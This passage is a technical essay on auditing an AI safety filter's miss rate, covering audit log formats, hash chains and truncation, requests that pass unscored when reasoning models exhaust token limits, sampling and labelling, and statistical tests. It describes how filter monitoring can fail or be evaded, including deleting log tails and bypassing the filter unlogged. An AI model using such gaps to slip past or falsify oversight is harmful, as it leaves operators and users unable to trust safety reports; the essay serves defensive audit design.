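Two technical standards may eventually fill in what Article 12 leaves open. In mid-2026, ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* listed the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 as "under publication", and the German standards body DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, cites it as a 2026 standard. The European draft prEN 18229-1 is further behind, and went out for comment on 28 May 2026, according to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, connects both to Article 12.

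Neither logging standard is yet "harmonised" under the AI Act. That status would make compliance easier, because a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported the first such standard in December 2026, and it covers quality management. According to their published abstracts, the two logging standards provide requirements and guidance for recording events, and ISO's also includes an information model. Neither abstract mentions error rates or calibration.

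Solozobov surveyed more than 25 existing formats, among them formats for medical AI, for the origin of data and for the decisions of rule engines. The survey included only formats with a published, machine-readable list of fields. None covered all four kinds of information Solozobov was looking for: what the model did, which rules the system applied, which other systems took part, and governance information such as human overrides. The closest was the decision log of Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that checks requests against written rules. It records an ID, a time, the input, the result and the policy version, but not a model's score or a human override.

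Solozobov's own format, the Decision Event Schema, covers all four criteria, but Solozobov also chose the criteria. Some of its rules are useful for an error audit. If a person overrides the system, the record must hold both the original and the final output. Nobody may change a sealed record, so later information goes into a new entry that refers to the decision ID. That entry could hold a reference label, and a further entry could correct the label without erasing it.

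The schema still omits much of what the comparison needs. It requires ten fields in every record, including the decision ID, the time, the output and whether a person intervened, but it does not require the score, the model version or the content. Fuller versions of the record have fields for a confidence score and the date of the last calibration, but not for the target rate or the inclusion probability, which an operator could add as extensions.

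The way the schema saves space causes a larger problem. Systems may write a short record of 200 to 500 bytes for routine decisions and keep more context for those that look risky or uncertain. This works well for investigating a known incident but very badly for measuring an FNR. A miss is a harmful request that the filter scored as safe, so the log would contain the least information about the requests the filter misjudged most badly.

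The invented operator can keep a full record of every request. Full records take an estimated 5 to 20 kilobytes each, or at most 20 gigabytes for a month's million requests. Solozobov estimates, without a benchmark, that a single writer that links its records by hashes could handle 3 to 13 full records a second, while the invented filter receives one request every 2.6 seconds on average.

### Requests that pass without a score

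A complete list of fields does not help when the filter never scored the request. Leong found this failure by accident. In a screening test, 35 language models had to rate the risk of prompts from 0 to 1, replying with only a number and using at most 16 tokens (word fragments) per reply. Of the 31 models in the main results file, 12 gave every prompt, even the harmless ones, a score near 1. Leong first suspected that their training had made them overcautious.

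The main cause was the 16-token limit. Reasoning models work through a question in hidden text before they answer, and that text counts towards the limit. Several models used all 16 tokens this way and returned an empty reply. Leong's software then scored each empty reply 1.0, the most dangerous value.

A follow-up test ran three reasoning models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. With a limit of 16 tokens, none of the 300 replies contained a score. With 500 tokens, 299 did, and the scores perfectly separated the harmful and harmless prompts. Newer models may need more or fewer tokens, but any model that reasons before it answers can run out of tokens before it gives a score.

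Intermediate limits are more treacherous. Leong measured how often o3 returned a valid score at limits between 10 and 300 tokens and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

P(valid score) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(T − T₅₀)))

Here T is the limit, T₅₀ is the limit at which half of the replies are valid, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. T₅₀ was 46 tokens for simple harmless prompts and 117 for harmful ones. The harmful prompts also carried a string of characters designed to confuse a filter, so the experiment cannot show whether the harm, the length or the added string made o3 reason longer. The experiment covered only one model, and Leong extended it to higher limits after seeing the first results.

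Whatever the cause, the gap between the curves is dangerous. At an 80-token limit, o3 returned a valid score for only about 13 percent of the harmful prompts, while the fitted curve implies more than 99 percent for the harmless ones. Suppose the invented filter ran on o3 with that limit and treated an empty reply as safe, and its traffic behaved like Leong's prompts. Over 99 percent of all replies would contain a valid score, so a dashboard would show no obvious problem, yet about 87 percent of the harmful requests would pass without a score.

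Leong's software used the opposite default, so its failures appeared as false alarms. The default affects whether anyone notices the failures. Suppose 10,000 requests in the invented month get no score, perhaps because of a token limit or a timeout, and 500 of them are harmful. If the system blocks all 10,000, the month's blocks rise from 14,700 to about 24,100, and users complain. If it allows all 10,000, blocks fall to about 14,100, and most operators would attribute the change to chance.

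Suppose the system allows these requests and doesn't log them, because it writes the audit record only after it receives a score. The filter works as promised on all other requests.

| | Requests | Harmful | Missed | FNR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Scored and logged | 990,000 | 4,500 | 225 | 5.0% |
| Unscored and unlogged | 10,000 | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| All traffic | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 725 | 14.5% |

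An audit of the log would report an FNR of 5 percent and conclude that the filter had met its target, but the true FNR is nearly three times as high. The unlogged requests are only 1 percent of the traffic, but they include 10 percent of the harmful requests, and the filter caught none of those. If harmful requests had been only as common among the unlogged requests as elsewhere, 50 would have gone unlogged, and the overall FNR would have been about 6 percent.

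Logging these requests, even without a score, would have prevented the wrong conclusion. Reviewers who sampled allowed requests at random would have drawn some of them, labelled them harmful and arrived at an estimate near 14.5 percent. The gateway that receives requests should therefore assign the decision ID and open the record before the filter runs. If no score arrives, the score field stays empty and the status field gives the reason, such as an empty reply or a timeout. Leong recommends treating empty replies as failures, never as a sign that the request was safe.

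### When a record counts as saved

A system can also write a record and then lose it. When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually holds the data in memory for a while before saving it to disk. If the machine loses power in between, the record is lost even though the user has already received an answer. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, argues that a system that answers before it has saved anything cannot guarantee that the record will survive a crash.

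Beshane's prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, evaluates a request against a policy, appends a record and returns a signed receipt. The operator must choose between a buffered mode and two synchronised modes. In buffered mode, the receipt marks the record as not yet durable. In the synchronised modes, the system waits for the operating system to confirm that the record is on disk before returning a receipt that marks it as durable. If a write fails, the system stops rather than continuing with a record missing from its log.

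Beshane measured the overhead of each mode on a computer with an Apple M4 Pro chip, using four parallel workers and 2,048-byte prompts.

| Mode | Median delay | Requests per second |
|---|---:|---:|
| Policy check, no record | 0.001 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Buffered record | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Record synchronised, data only | 16.0 ms | 240 |
| Record synchronised, data and file details | 16.0 ms | 244 |

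Waiting for the disk cuts throughput by a factor of more than 110 compared with buffering. Adding workers doesn't help, because they all queue for the lock that keeps the records in order. With eight workers, the system still handles about 243 requests a second, and each request waits about 32 milliseconds.

The delay would matter less for a safety filter than these figures suggest. The policy in Beshane's test was a simple text pattern that took about a microsecond to check, so almost any other step would be slow by comparison. A language model that judges requests takes much longer. In one of Leong's tests, GPT-4o-mini took a median of 667 milliseconds to score a query, and 16 milliseconds would add about 2 percent to that. At 240 requests a second, a single machine could log about 620 million requests in a 30-day month. The invented operator could therefore easily save every record before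 it replies, although a large social network would have to divide its log among many machines. Beshane tested only one computer, with no network in between, so results on other set-ups will differ.

### Edited, deleted and unwritten records

An operator or intruder may have reasons to change the log. Deleting 100 of the 250 misses from the invented month would lower the apparent FNR from 5 to about 3 percent. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, applies the old computer security rule that a system which cannot prevent a compromise should at least record it reliably.

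The usual tool for detecting tampering is a hash chain. Each record contains a hash of the whole previous record, including the earlier hash stored in it. If someone changes the score in record 373,812, that record's hash changes and no longer matches the copy in record 373,813. Deleting a record from the middle or swapping two records also causes a mismatch.

Deleting records from the end of the chain leaves no such mismatch. If someone deletes the last 100,000 records of the month, the remaining 900,000 still match one another. *PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) reports this limitation in the log of its prototype, which filters what an AI assistant sees on a shared screen. The function that checks the log detects changed or reordered records, but it accepts a log with the end missing and even an empty one.

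Someone who controls the whole log can also change one record and recompute every later hash, so that the new chain is still consistent. The defence is to give an outsider some evidence, and RuntimeGuard-AI V2 offers two kinds. The person who sent a request can keep the signed receipt and later challenge the operator to produce the matching record. The system can also group records into batches and compute a single hash for each batch using a Merkle tree, which hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. An auditor who holds this final hash can check that a particular record belongs to the batch without reading the others. Sealing a batch of 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds, and checking one record took about 4 microseconds.

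If the hypothetical operator sent an auditor the final hash and the record count every night, nobody could later remove or alter an earlier day's records unnoticed. The current day's records would remain exposed, because the operator could suppress them before sending that night's hash. Beshane adds that a dishonest operator could show different versions of the log to different people, who would find out only by comparing their copies.

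RuntimeGuard-AI V2 also uses sequence numbers, checking on restart that the records run from 0 upwards without a gap. But a request gets a number only when the system logs it, so a request that bypasses the filter, or fails before the system creates a record, leaves no gap. Even if the log of the 990,000 scored requests were signed, sealed and externally witnessed, the FNR calculated from it would still be 5 percent.

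### Comparing the log with the traffic

To find requests that never entered the log, the operator needs a separate count, which could come from the gateway in front of the chatbot or from the billing system. The count must cover every request, including those that skip the filter, and the software that produces it must not fail together with the log. In the invented month, the gateway would count 1,000,000 requests and the log would contain 990,000.

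Totals can match by coincidence, for example if the system lost 10,000 records and wrote 10,000 others twice because users' apps retried their requests. Comparing decision IDs avoids this problem. RuntimeGuard-AI V2 prevents such duplicates by returning the original receipt when an identical request arrives under the same ID. Comparing the counts by hour, language and model version also helps, because a 1 percent loss over the month may turn out to be a total loss during one seven-hour outage, or for one type of file.

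A known gap still leaves the error rate uncertain, and by more than its size suggests. Suppose that an auditor has established that the logged traffic contains 4,500 harmful requests and 225 misses, and knows that another 10,000 requests passed without a record. If h of those were harmful, the overall FNR is

(225 + h) / (4,500 + h)

If the gap contains no harmful requests, the FNR is 5 percent. If all 10,000 missing requests were harmful, it is about 71 percent. That extreme is implausible, but the log can't rule it out, and an attacker who found a way around the filter would raise the FNR towards it. Even 100 missing requests, one in every 10,000, could raise the FNR to 7.1 percent. Harmful requests are so rare in this traffic that a small fraction of lost records can contain more of them than the audit counted.

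If the missing requests survive elsewhere, such as in users' stored conversation histories, the operator can narrow the range by sending a random sample of them to reviewers. Otherwise, the operator should report the FNR for logged traffic and how much traffic is missing from the log.

### Keeping content for reviewers

Most of the formats and prototypes above avoid storing what users wrote. Solozobov recommends recording personal data as hashes, RuntimeGuard-AI V2 stores hashes and selected details in place of the prompt, and the PerceptFence log holds only information about each decision. These choices serve data minimisation, the principle in EU data protection law that an organisation should hold no more personal data than it needs. They also make relabelling impossible, because a reviewer would need to read the original text.

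Beshane points out that hashing does not keep a value private when there are few possible values. For example, anyone who has the hash of a phone number can hash every possible phone number and look for the match.

One solution is to keep the hash and a pointer in the log and store the text separately, encrypted with its own key. When the retention period ends or a user demands erasure, the operator destroys the key. Nobody can then read the text, but the log record has not changed, so the hash chain remains valid. Solozobov suggests a similar combination of separate storage and revocable keys to reconcile permanent logs with the right to erasure.

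The operator must still decide how much to keep. In the invented month, 99.5 percent of requests are harmless, and many of them will be private. A random 1 percent sample would contain 10,000 requests, of which about 50 would be harmful and two or three would be misses, too few to distinguish an FNR of 5 percent from one of 10 percent with any confidence. A 10 percent sample would contain about 25 misses but require storing 100,000 conversations. Keeping a larger share of the high-scoring requests would yield more harmful ones for the same amount of storage, as long as each record holds its inclusion probability. The sample must also include some low-scoring requests, because the worst misses are among them.

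The retention period is also a compromise. A short period protects users and forces reviewers to work quickly, but once the text is deleted, nobody can check a disputed label or apply a new guideline to an old decision. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies to logs and does not require anyone to keep the full text of requests. For a filter with monthly targets, it seems reasonable to keep the sampled text for a few months and the records and labels for longer.

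Deletion can also distort the sample. Users who asked for something harmful may be more likely than others to erase their conversations, and if the operator drops those requests from the sample, the measured FNR will probably be too low. The operator should therefore keep the audit record after the text is deleted, and add the date and reason for the deletion, so that reviewers can count the requests they could not judge.

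## Finding out which logged decisions were wrong

At the end of the hypothetical month, the operator has 1,000,000 audit records and no reference labels. At one minute per request, a reviewer would need about nine years of full-time work to read them all, so the operator has to choose which to read. Reading only the blocked requests and those that people complained about would find most of the harmful requests but leave most misses uncounted, so an FNR calculated from those labels alone will usually be too low.

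### Labels that depend on the filter's decision

Medical researchers met this problem in screening tests. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a hypothetical example of 500 patients scanned for cancer. Only a biopsy shows whether a patient has cancer, and doctors recommend one mainly after an abnormal scan.

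| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan missed 5 of 55 cancers, an FNR of 9 percent. But doctors biopsied three in four patients with an abnormal scan and only one in ten with a normal scan. Each biopsied patient with a normal scan therefore represents ten patients with normal scans, so the 5 missed cancers become 50. Scaling up the 50 detected cancers in the same way gives about 67, so the FNR is 50 out of 117, or 43 percent. This distortion is called verification bias, and the correction in the last column comes from Begg and Greenes (1983).

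An estimate of a filter's precision is unbiased if the filter's decision alone determines which items get a label. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that a medical test's predictive values, the counterpart of precision, stay unbiased in that case but not if other information about the patient also influences who gets checked. An operator can therefore estimate precision correctly by labelling a random sample of its blocks. Labelling only the blocks that users appealed would bias the estimate, because people with legitimate questions are more likely to appeal.

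Machine-learning researchers call a closely related problem selective labels, which Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). For example, a court learns whether a defendant would have skipped trial only if the judge releases them. D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data "were collected under the very decision system we seek to improve". Lakkaraju and colleagues get around this by using the differences between judges, since the cases of lenient judges show what happens to people whom stricter judges would have detained. A filter with a single threshold doesn't provide this variation in leniency.

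Patterns learned from selective labels can even reverse in cases without labels. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on heart recordings (ECGs) from patients whose doctors had sent them for an invasive examination, to predict which patients would need a procedure to restore blood flow. Among examined patients, the models scored 0.74 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Among patients who had no such examination, the models scored 0.38 to 0.48 at predicting serious heart events within 30 days, which is worse than guessing.

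The two outcomes differ, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but Schubert and colleagues also reproduced the effect in a simulation. Doctors send a patient with a normal-looking ECG for an invasive examination only when something else worries them, so among examined patients, normal-looking ECGs can be associated with disease. Labels from user reports on a social network could mislead in the same way if people report low-scoring posts mainly when something else about them is alarming.

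Unlike the hospital and the court, the invented operator can label any stored request by having someone read it. This works less well for filters that judge a chatbot's answers. If the filter stops an answer before the model finishes it, nobody can read the rest. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that blocking limits what the company can learn about how its models would otherwise act.

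### From labelled requests to error rates

The remedy is to let chance decide which requests reviewers read, with probabilities that the operator sets.

1. Divide all requests into groups, using information that the system recorded for each of them, such as the action and the score. Requests that never got a score form their own group.
2. Give every group an inclusion probability above zero and store it in each record.
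3. Draw requests at random with those probabilities, and have reviewers label them.
4. Weight each labelled request by 1 divided by its inclusion probability.
5. Add up the weights of the harmful requests that the filter allowed. The sum is the estimated number of misses. The same sum for harmful requests that it blocked gives the estimated number of catches.
6. Calculate FNR = misses / (misses + catches).

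For the FPR, the operator adds up the weights of the harmless requests instead and divides the wrongful blocks by all harmless requests.

The weights make the estimated counts correct on average. A request with an inclusion probability of 0.01 enters the sample one time in 100 and counts as 100 requests when it does, so it contributes 1 on average, whatever its score and however bad the filter. The estimated FNR is a ratio of these counts, so it has a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows.

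Begg and Greenes' correction uses the same arithmetic, with weights of 100/75 and 400/40 in the cancer example. But hospitals don't choose patients for biopsy at random, so the correction has to assume that only the scan result influenced who had one. That assumption would be false if a family history of cancer also influenced the choice. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that, if a decision-maker used information missing from the data, researchers can generally only narrow the answer to a range. Selecting cases at random with recorded probabilities rules this problem out.

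An inclusion probability of zero cannot be corrected afterwards. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that the usual corrections need every case to have some chance of being labelled, and that this is rarely true when labels depend on human decisions, because cases that look obvious never get labelled. For a filter, the obvious cases are requests with very low scores. If the operator never samples those, the formula counts none of their misses.

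### Why the FPR is cheap to measure

Suppose reviewers label 1,000 of the 14,700 blocked requests, chosen at random, and find 323 harmful ones. Each labelled request represents 14.7 blocked requests, so the estimate is about 4,750 correct blocks and 9,950 wrongful ones, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 410. Dividing the wrongful blocks by the roughly 995,000 harmless requests gives an FPR of 1.00 percent, plus or minus 0.04 percentage points. Even 100 labels would put the FPR between about 0.86 and 1.14 percent.

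The FPR takes little review to estimate because every wrongful block is among the 14,700 blocked requests, and wrongful blocks are common there. Its denominator also hardly depends on the number of misses.

Misses are 250 requests among 985,300. A uniform random sample of 2,000 allowed requests contains half a miss on average, and each miss found counts as 493. If the operator already knows that there were 4,750 catches, these are the likely results:

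| Misses found among 2,000 | Chance | Estimated misses | Estimated FNR |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 60% | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 31% | 493 | 9.4% |
| 2 | 8% | 985 | 17.2% |

The estimated number of misses is right on average, but no possible result gives an estimated FNR close to the true 5 percent. In most months the operator would find no misses and might report that the filter is perfect.

Cronin and Vickers describe a published example from medicine, a study of a cervical cancer test in which 122 of the 435 participants had the definitive examination. After correcting for verification bias, the study reported that the test caught 100 percent of cases. One missed case among the examined participants would have lowered that estimate to 70 percent. They conclude that the standard corrections are inadequate when few false negatives turn up. This limitation applies to audits of a good filter, which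 will always produce few false negatives.

### Splitting the allowed requests by score

The operator can do better by looking where misses are most likely. Suppose 15,300 of the allowed requests scored just below the threshold and contain 200 of the misses, while the other 970,000 contain the remaining 50. The operator doesn't know how many misses each group contains, but it can guess that the first group is riskier and sample it more heavily.

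| Group | Requests | Harmful | Labelled | Weight | Harmful requests expected in the sample |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Blocked | 14,700 | 4,750 | 1,000 | 14.7 | 323 |
| Allowed, just below the threshold | 15,300 | 200 | 1,500 | 10.2 | 20 |
| Allowed, all others | 970,000 | 50 | 3,000 | 323 | 0.15 |

This plan takes 5,500 labels, or about 92 hours at a minute each. The 20 or so misses just below the threshold give a usable estimate of that group's total. Splitting the 4,500 labels for allowed requests this way gives a standard error of about 134 for the estimated number of misses. Spreading them evenly over all allowed requests would give a standard error of about 234, nearly as large as the actual total of 250 misses.

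Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the 970,000 low-scoring requests. In six of every seven months, reviewers would find no misses among the 3,000 of these requests that they label. If they also estimate 200 misses and 4,750 catches in the other two groups, the estimated FNR is 200 / 4,950, or 4.0 percent, which is well within the target.

But finding none among 3,000 doesn't mean there are none among 970,000. If a share s of the group is harmful, the chance of drawing no harmful request is (1 − s)^3000. That chance falls to 5 percent when s is about 0.1 percent, so the 95 percent upper bound is about 970 misses. With 970 misses there, the FNR would be

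(200 + 970) / (200 + 970 + 4,750) ≈ 20 percent

This leaves out the sampling error in the other two groups. The labels are therefore compatible with a true FNR of four times the target, even though the estimate from them is 4 percent. If reviewers happen to find one miss, the estimate rises to 9.9 percent.

Finding misses by labelling alone takes a lot of reviewing. If reviewers labelled 30,000 of these requests and found no miss, the group could still contain 97 misses, for an FNR of 5.9 percent. To find ten of the 50 real misses, they would have to read about 194,000 requests. The operator can also pool its samples over a year, and OpenAI accepts that its own monitoring may need prolonged observation to detect rare failures. But pooling gives a yearly average, possibly across several versions of the filter, which is a poor guide to any one month.

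### Reviewers who make mistakes

The calculations so far assume that reviewers make no mistakes. Now suppose they recognise every harmful request but wrongly call 0.1 percent of harmless ones harmful, which is a very low error rate by most standards. If they read all the allowed requests, they would add about 985 false misses to the 250 real ones. The apparent FNR would be 1,235 / 5,985, or about 21 percent, although the true rate is 5 percent. The same error rate would add only about ten false catches among the blocked requests.

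The usual repair is a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade answers. Let θ be the true share of harmful items, p the share that the reviewer calls harmful, sensitivity the share of harmful items that the reviewer recognises, and specificity the share of harmless items that the reviewer correctly passes. Then

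p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the allowed requests, p is 1,235 / 985,300, or 0.1253 percent. With a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.999, the formula gives 0.0254 percent, which corresponds to the 250 real misses.

It does so only because the specificity is exactly right. If the operator believed that its reviewers wrongly flag 0.05 percent of harmless requests instead of 0.1 percent, the formula would give about 743 misses and an FNR of 13.5 percent. If it believed the rate was 0.15 percent, the formula would give a negative number of misses.

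To measure the specificity, the operator needs a set of harmless requests whose labels it trusts. Lee and colleagues give a formula for how uncertainty in the specificity carries over into θ. With 1,000 such requests, that uncertainty alone gives the corrected number of misses a standard error of about 985. Estimating the number to within 100 would take about 380,000 requests. The method needs far fewer labels when harm is common. In one of their examples, where a grader marks 30 percent of answers correct, about 200 human-labelled answers give an interval less than ten percentage points wide. But ten percentage points of the allowed traffic here would be nearly 100,000 requests.

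A second, more careful reading of only the apparent misses takes much less work, since the stratified sample has about 25 of them. It matters most in the large group, where the 3,000 labels would contain about three false misses, each counted as 323 misses. It doesn't catch harmful requests that the first reviewer labelled harmless.

Those errors cancel out if they are equally common among blocked and allowed requests. A reviewer who overlooks one harmful request in ten in both groups would count 225 misses and 4,275 catches, which is still an FNR of 5 percent. But reviewers probably overlook more of the allowed ones, because the harmful requests that get past the filter tend to be subtle. If the reviewer overlooks a tenth of the misses and none of the catches, the measured FNR is 4.5 percent.

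### Disagreement, blinding and late labels

Lee and colleagues assume that human labellers agree or that a fixed procedure has settled their disputes. The choice of procedure can determine whether the filter passes. Suppose two reviewers read the 1,500 requests just below the threshold, agree that 20 are harmful and disagree about another ten. If the filter caught 4,750 harmful requests and nobody finds a miss elsewhere, the FNR is 4.1 percent when a harmful label requires both votes and 6.1 percent when one vote is enough. The operator should choose the rule before seeing the labels, store both votes and report both figures.

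When harm is rare, two reviewers can agree on nearly every request and still disagree about which ones are harmful. If each calls five of 3,000 requests harmful, with no overlap, they still agree on 99.7 percent of the requests. Their agreement rate on the requests that at least one of them called harmful is more informative.

Some disputes depend on how much of the conversation the reviewer sees. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes an example from Anthropic in which a user slowly builds up a romance scam under the pretence of helping a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. The scam is apparent only when the messages are read together. If people labelled the 199 calibration examples one message at a time, the reviewers of the live traffic should do the same. Otherwise the realised FNR will include kinds of misses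 that the calibration never covered. A separate count by whole conversation is still useful because it is closer to the harm that users can do.

Reviewers should also not know what the filter decided. If they see "allowed" beside a request and therefore dismiss one in five real misses, the measured FNR falls from 5 to 4 percent. If they see "blocked" and therefore accept one in ten wrongful blocks as justified, the measured FNR falls from 5 to 4.2 percent and the FPR from 1.0 to 0.9 percent. Both errors make the filter look more accurate than it is. The operator can avoid them by mixing blocked and allowed requests in one queue and hiding the score, the action and the chatbot's reply, since a refusal would reveal the decision.

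Labels also arrive late, and the last to arrive are seldom typical, because clear cases take a minute while disputed ones wait for a specialist. Suppose again that no misses are found elsewhere, and that by the reporting date reviewers have finished 1,450 of the 1,500 requests just below the threshold and found 15 misses. If none of the other 50 is harmful, the FNR is 3.1 percent, and if all of them are, it is 12.2 percent. An operator that leaves out the unfinished requests is assuming that they resemble the finished ones. If it must report on a fixed date, it should publish the range and revise it later.

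### Model graders and a human check

Because human labels are expensive, many companies use a language model as the reviewer. A model can grade all 1,000,000 requests before the operator deletes the text, but its verdicts are easy to mistake for the truth. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 assesses each of its own conversations for misuse. At a 1 percent FPR, it flags 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful. This figure measures agreement with another model and excludes harmful conversations that both models miss, so the true FNR could be well above 22 percent.

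Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The post is about testing AI models, but its advice on graders also applies to audits of filters. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that the post tells developers to validate AI graders against human judgement and to report statistical uncertainty. According to Kumari, the post's reasons are that a grader may overlook harmful information, favour long answers, prefer models from its own company, or pass an answer with harmful content because it also includes a warning.

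A method from 2023, prediction-powered inference, builds the human check into the estimate. The model grades everything, and humans label a random subsample. In the later version that Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes, called PPI++, the estimated share of harmful items is

human share in the subsample + λ × (grader's share in all items − grader's share in the subsample)

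The bracket shows whether the subsample happened to contain more or fewer flagged items than the traffic as a whole, and λ determines how strongly to adjust for that. The original method sets λ to 1. With λ fixed, a poor grader makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate is still right on average because the human labels measure the grader's errors.

How much the method helps depends on how rare harm is. Suppose a grader flags 1,000 of the 970,000 low-scoring requests, including 40 of the 50 misses. The raw count of flags would give an FNR of about 20 percent. If humans then check 3,000 of the requests at random, they would expect to find about three of the grader's 960 false flags. With λ at 1, each false flag they find lowers the estimate by 323, so finding one gives an estimate of 677 misses and finding five gives minus 617.

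The standard error is about 560, compared with 127 for the human labels alone. PPI++ avoids this increase by choosing λ to reduce the variance. Here λ is about 0.04, and the standard error only falls from 127 to 125. When harm is rare, the variance falls by a fraction roughly equal to the grader's precision times its recall, which here is 0.04 × 0.8, or about 3 percent. Just below the threshold, where misses are more common, a grader with the same recall and 50 percent precision would cut the variance by 40 percent.

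The Rogan-Gladen formula can also correct for a grader's errors. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the human-labelled items come from a different mix than the items under test, while the Rogan-Gladen formula stays valid as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Fiedler shows that this condition can easily fail. He had Mistral Large, a language model, grade two other models' answers to biology questions. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), the grader scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. When a grader's accuracy differs this way, applying a correction estimated on one model's answers to the other's can even reverse the comparison between them.

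Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice for a filter audit. The operator can draw its human-labelled subsample at random from the traffic it wants to measure, so the two mixes match by design. The Rogan-Gladen formula is riskier, because a grader tested on ordinary harmful requests will probably do worse on those that already got past the filter. With either method, the operator needs fresh human labels whenever the filter or the grader changes.

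When misses are this rare, the grader is more useful for sorting requests than for adjusting the average. Humans can read all 1,000 flagged requests, which finds 40 of the 50 misses, and then sample 3,000 of the 969,000 that the grader passed. This takes 1,000 extra labels and cuts the standard error of the estimated number of misses in the low-scoring group from 127 to 57. But the upper bound hardly changes, because even if the 3,000 contain no miss, there could still be about 970 misses among the requests that the grader passed, and the FNR could still be about 20 percent.

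## Testing the realised rate against the target

The tests are easier to follow with a simpler audit than the stratified one. In this audit, reviewers have confirmed 400 harmful requests, chosen at random from the 5,000 in the invented month. The filter missed 28 of them, or 7 percent, against a target of 5 percent. The operator has to decide whether the filter is worse than its target or the sample had unusually many misses by chance. Even for this simpler audit, reviewers would have to read about 80,000 requests to find 400 harmful ones, because only one request in 200 is harmful.

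### An exact test for one sample

If the filter's true FNR is exactly 5 percent, the number of misses among 400 harmful requests follows a binomial distribution:

P(k misses) = C(400, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(400 − k)

Here C(400, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 400. The expected number of misses at a 5 percent FNR is 20. Adding up the probabilities for 28 or more misses gives a one-sided p-value of 4.8 percent. A true FNR below 5 percent would make 28 or more misses even less likely, so the test rejects the claim that the FNR is at most 5 percent at the usual 5 percent level. With 27 misses, the p-value would have been 7.3 percent, and the test would not have rejected the claim.

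The Clopper-Pearson interval inverts the test to find every rate that the observed count does not rule out. At its lower end, 28 or more misses would occur 2.5 percent of the time, and at its upper end, 28 or fewer would. For this audit the interval runs from 4.7 to 10.0 percent. It contains the target even though the one-sided test rejected it, because a two-sided interval allows only half of the 5 percent error on each side. The one-sided 95 percent lower bound is 5.02 percent, just above the target. The operator therefore has to choose between the one-sided test and the two-sided interval before seeing the count.

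If a system misses none of n harmful requests, the one-sided upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/n. This shortcut, called the rule of three, approximates the calculation that gave the 0.1 percent bound for the 3,000 low-scoring requests.

The binomial test treats the month's requests as a sample of what the filter might receive. If the auditor only wants to know whether the filter missed more than 250 of that month's 5,000 harmful requests, the hypergeometric distribution gives a slightly lower p-value, about 4 percent, because the 400 are a sizeable share of the 5,000.

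### The right test depends on the promise

The binomial test is a test of whether the invented filter's true FNR is above 5 percent, but the operator never promised that it would be 5 percent or lower. The guarantee in the audit records, based on 199 calibration examples, covers only the average FNR across calibrations. The true FNR varies from one calibration to the next according to a Beta(10, 190) distribution.

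Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derives the exact distribution of later errors under such a guarantee, assuming only exchangeability and no tied scores. Translated to this filter, the first harmful request after launch has a 10 in 200 chance of being a miss. If the filter misses it, the chance for the next one rises to 11 in 201, because a miss suggests that the calibration set the threshold too high. After k misses among m requests, the chance is (10 + k) / (200 + m). The total then follows a beta-binomial distribution:

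P(k misses) = C(400, k) × B(k + 10, 590 − k) / B(10, 190)

B is the beta function. The average is still 20 misses, but the standard deviation rises from 4.4 to 7.5, and 28 or more misses now occur 15.7 percent of the time. The auditor would need to find 35 misses, or 8.75 percent, for the result to be significant at the 5 percent level.

An operator that gave the 95 percent confidence guarantee would have allowed only four misses among its 199 examples, so its true FNR should usually be well below 5 percent. That makes the same audit result much harder to explain.

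| What the auditor asks | Distribution of misses | Chance of 28 or more | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Is this filter's true FNR above 5%? | Binomial, 5% | 4.8% | Yes, narrowly |
| Does the result contradict the average guarantee? | Beta-binomial (10, 190) | 15.7% | No |
| Would it contradict the confidence guarantee? | Beta-binomial (5, 195) | 0.6% | Yes: the traffic has probably changed, or the operator made an error |

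These answers are compatible. If many operators each calibrated a filter on 199 examples and then audited it on 400 harmful requests of the same kind, about 92 percent of the filters with 28 misses would have a true FNR above 5 percent. This filter's true FNR is therefore probably above 5 percent, though its operator may still have done exactly what it promised.

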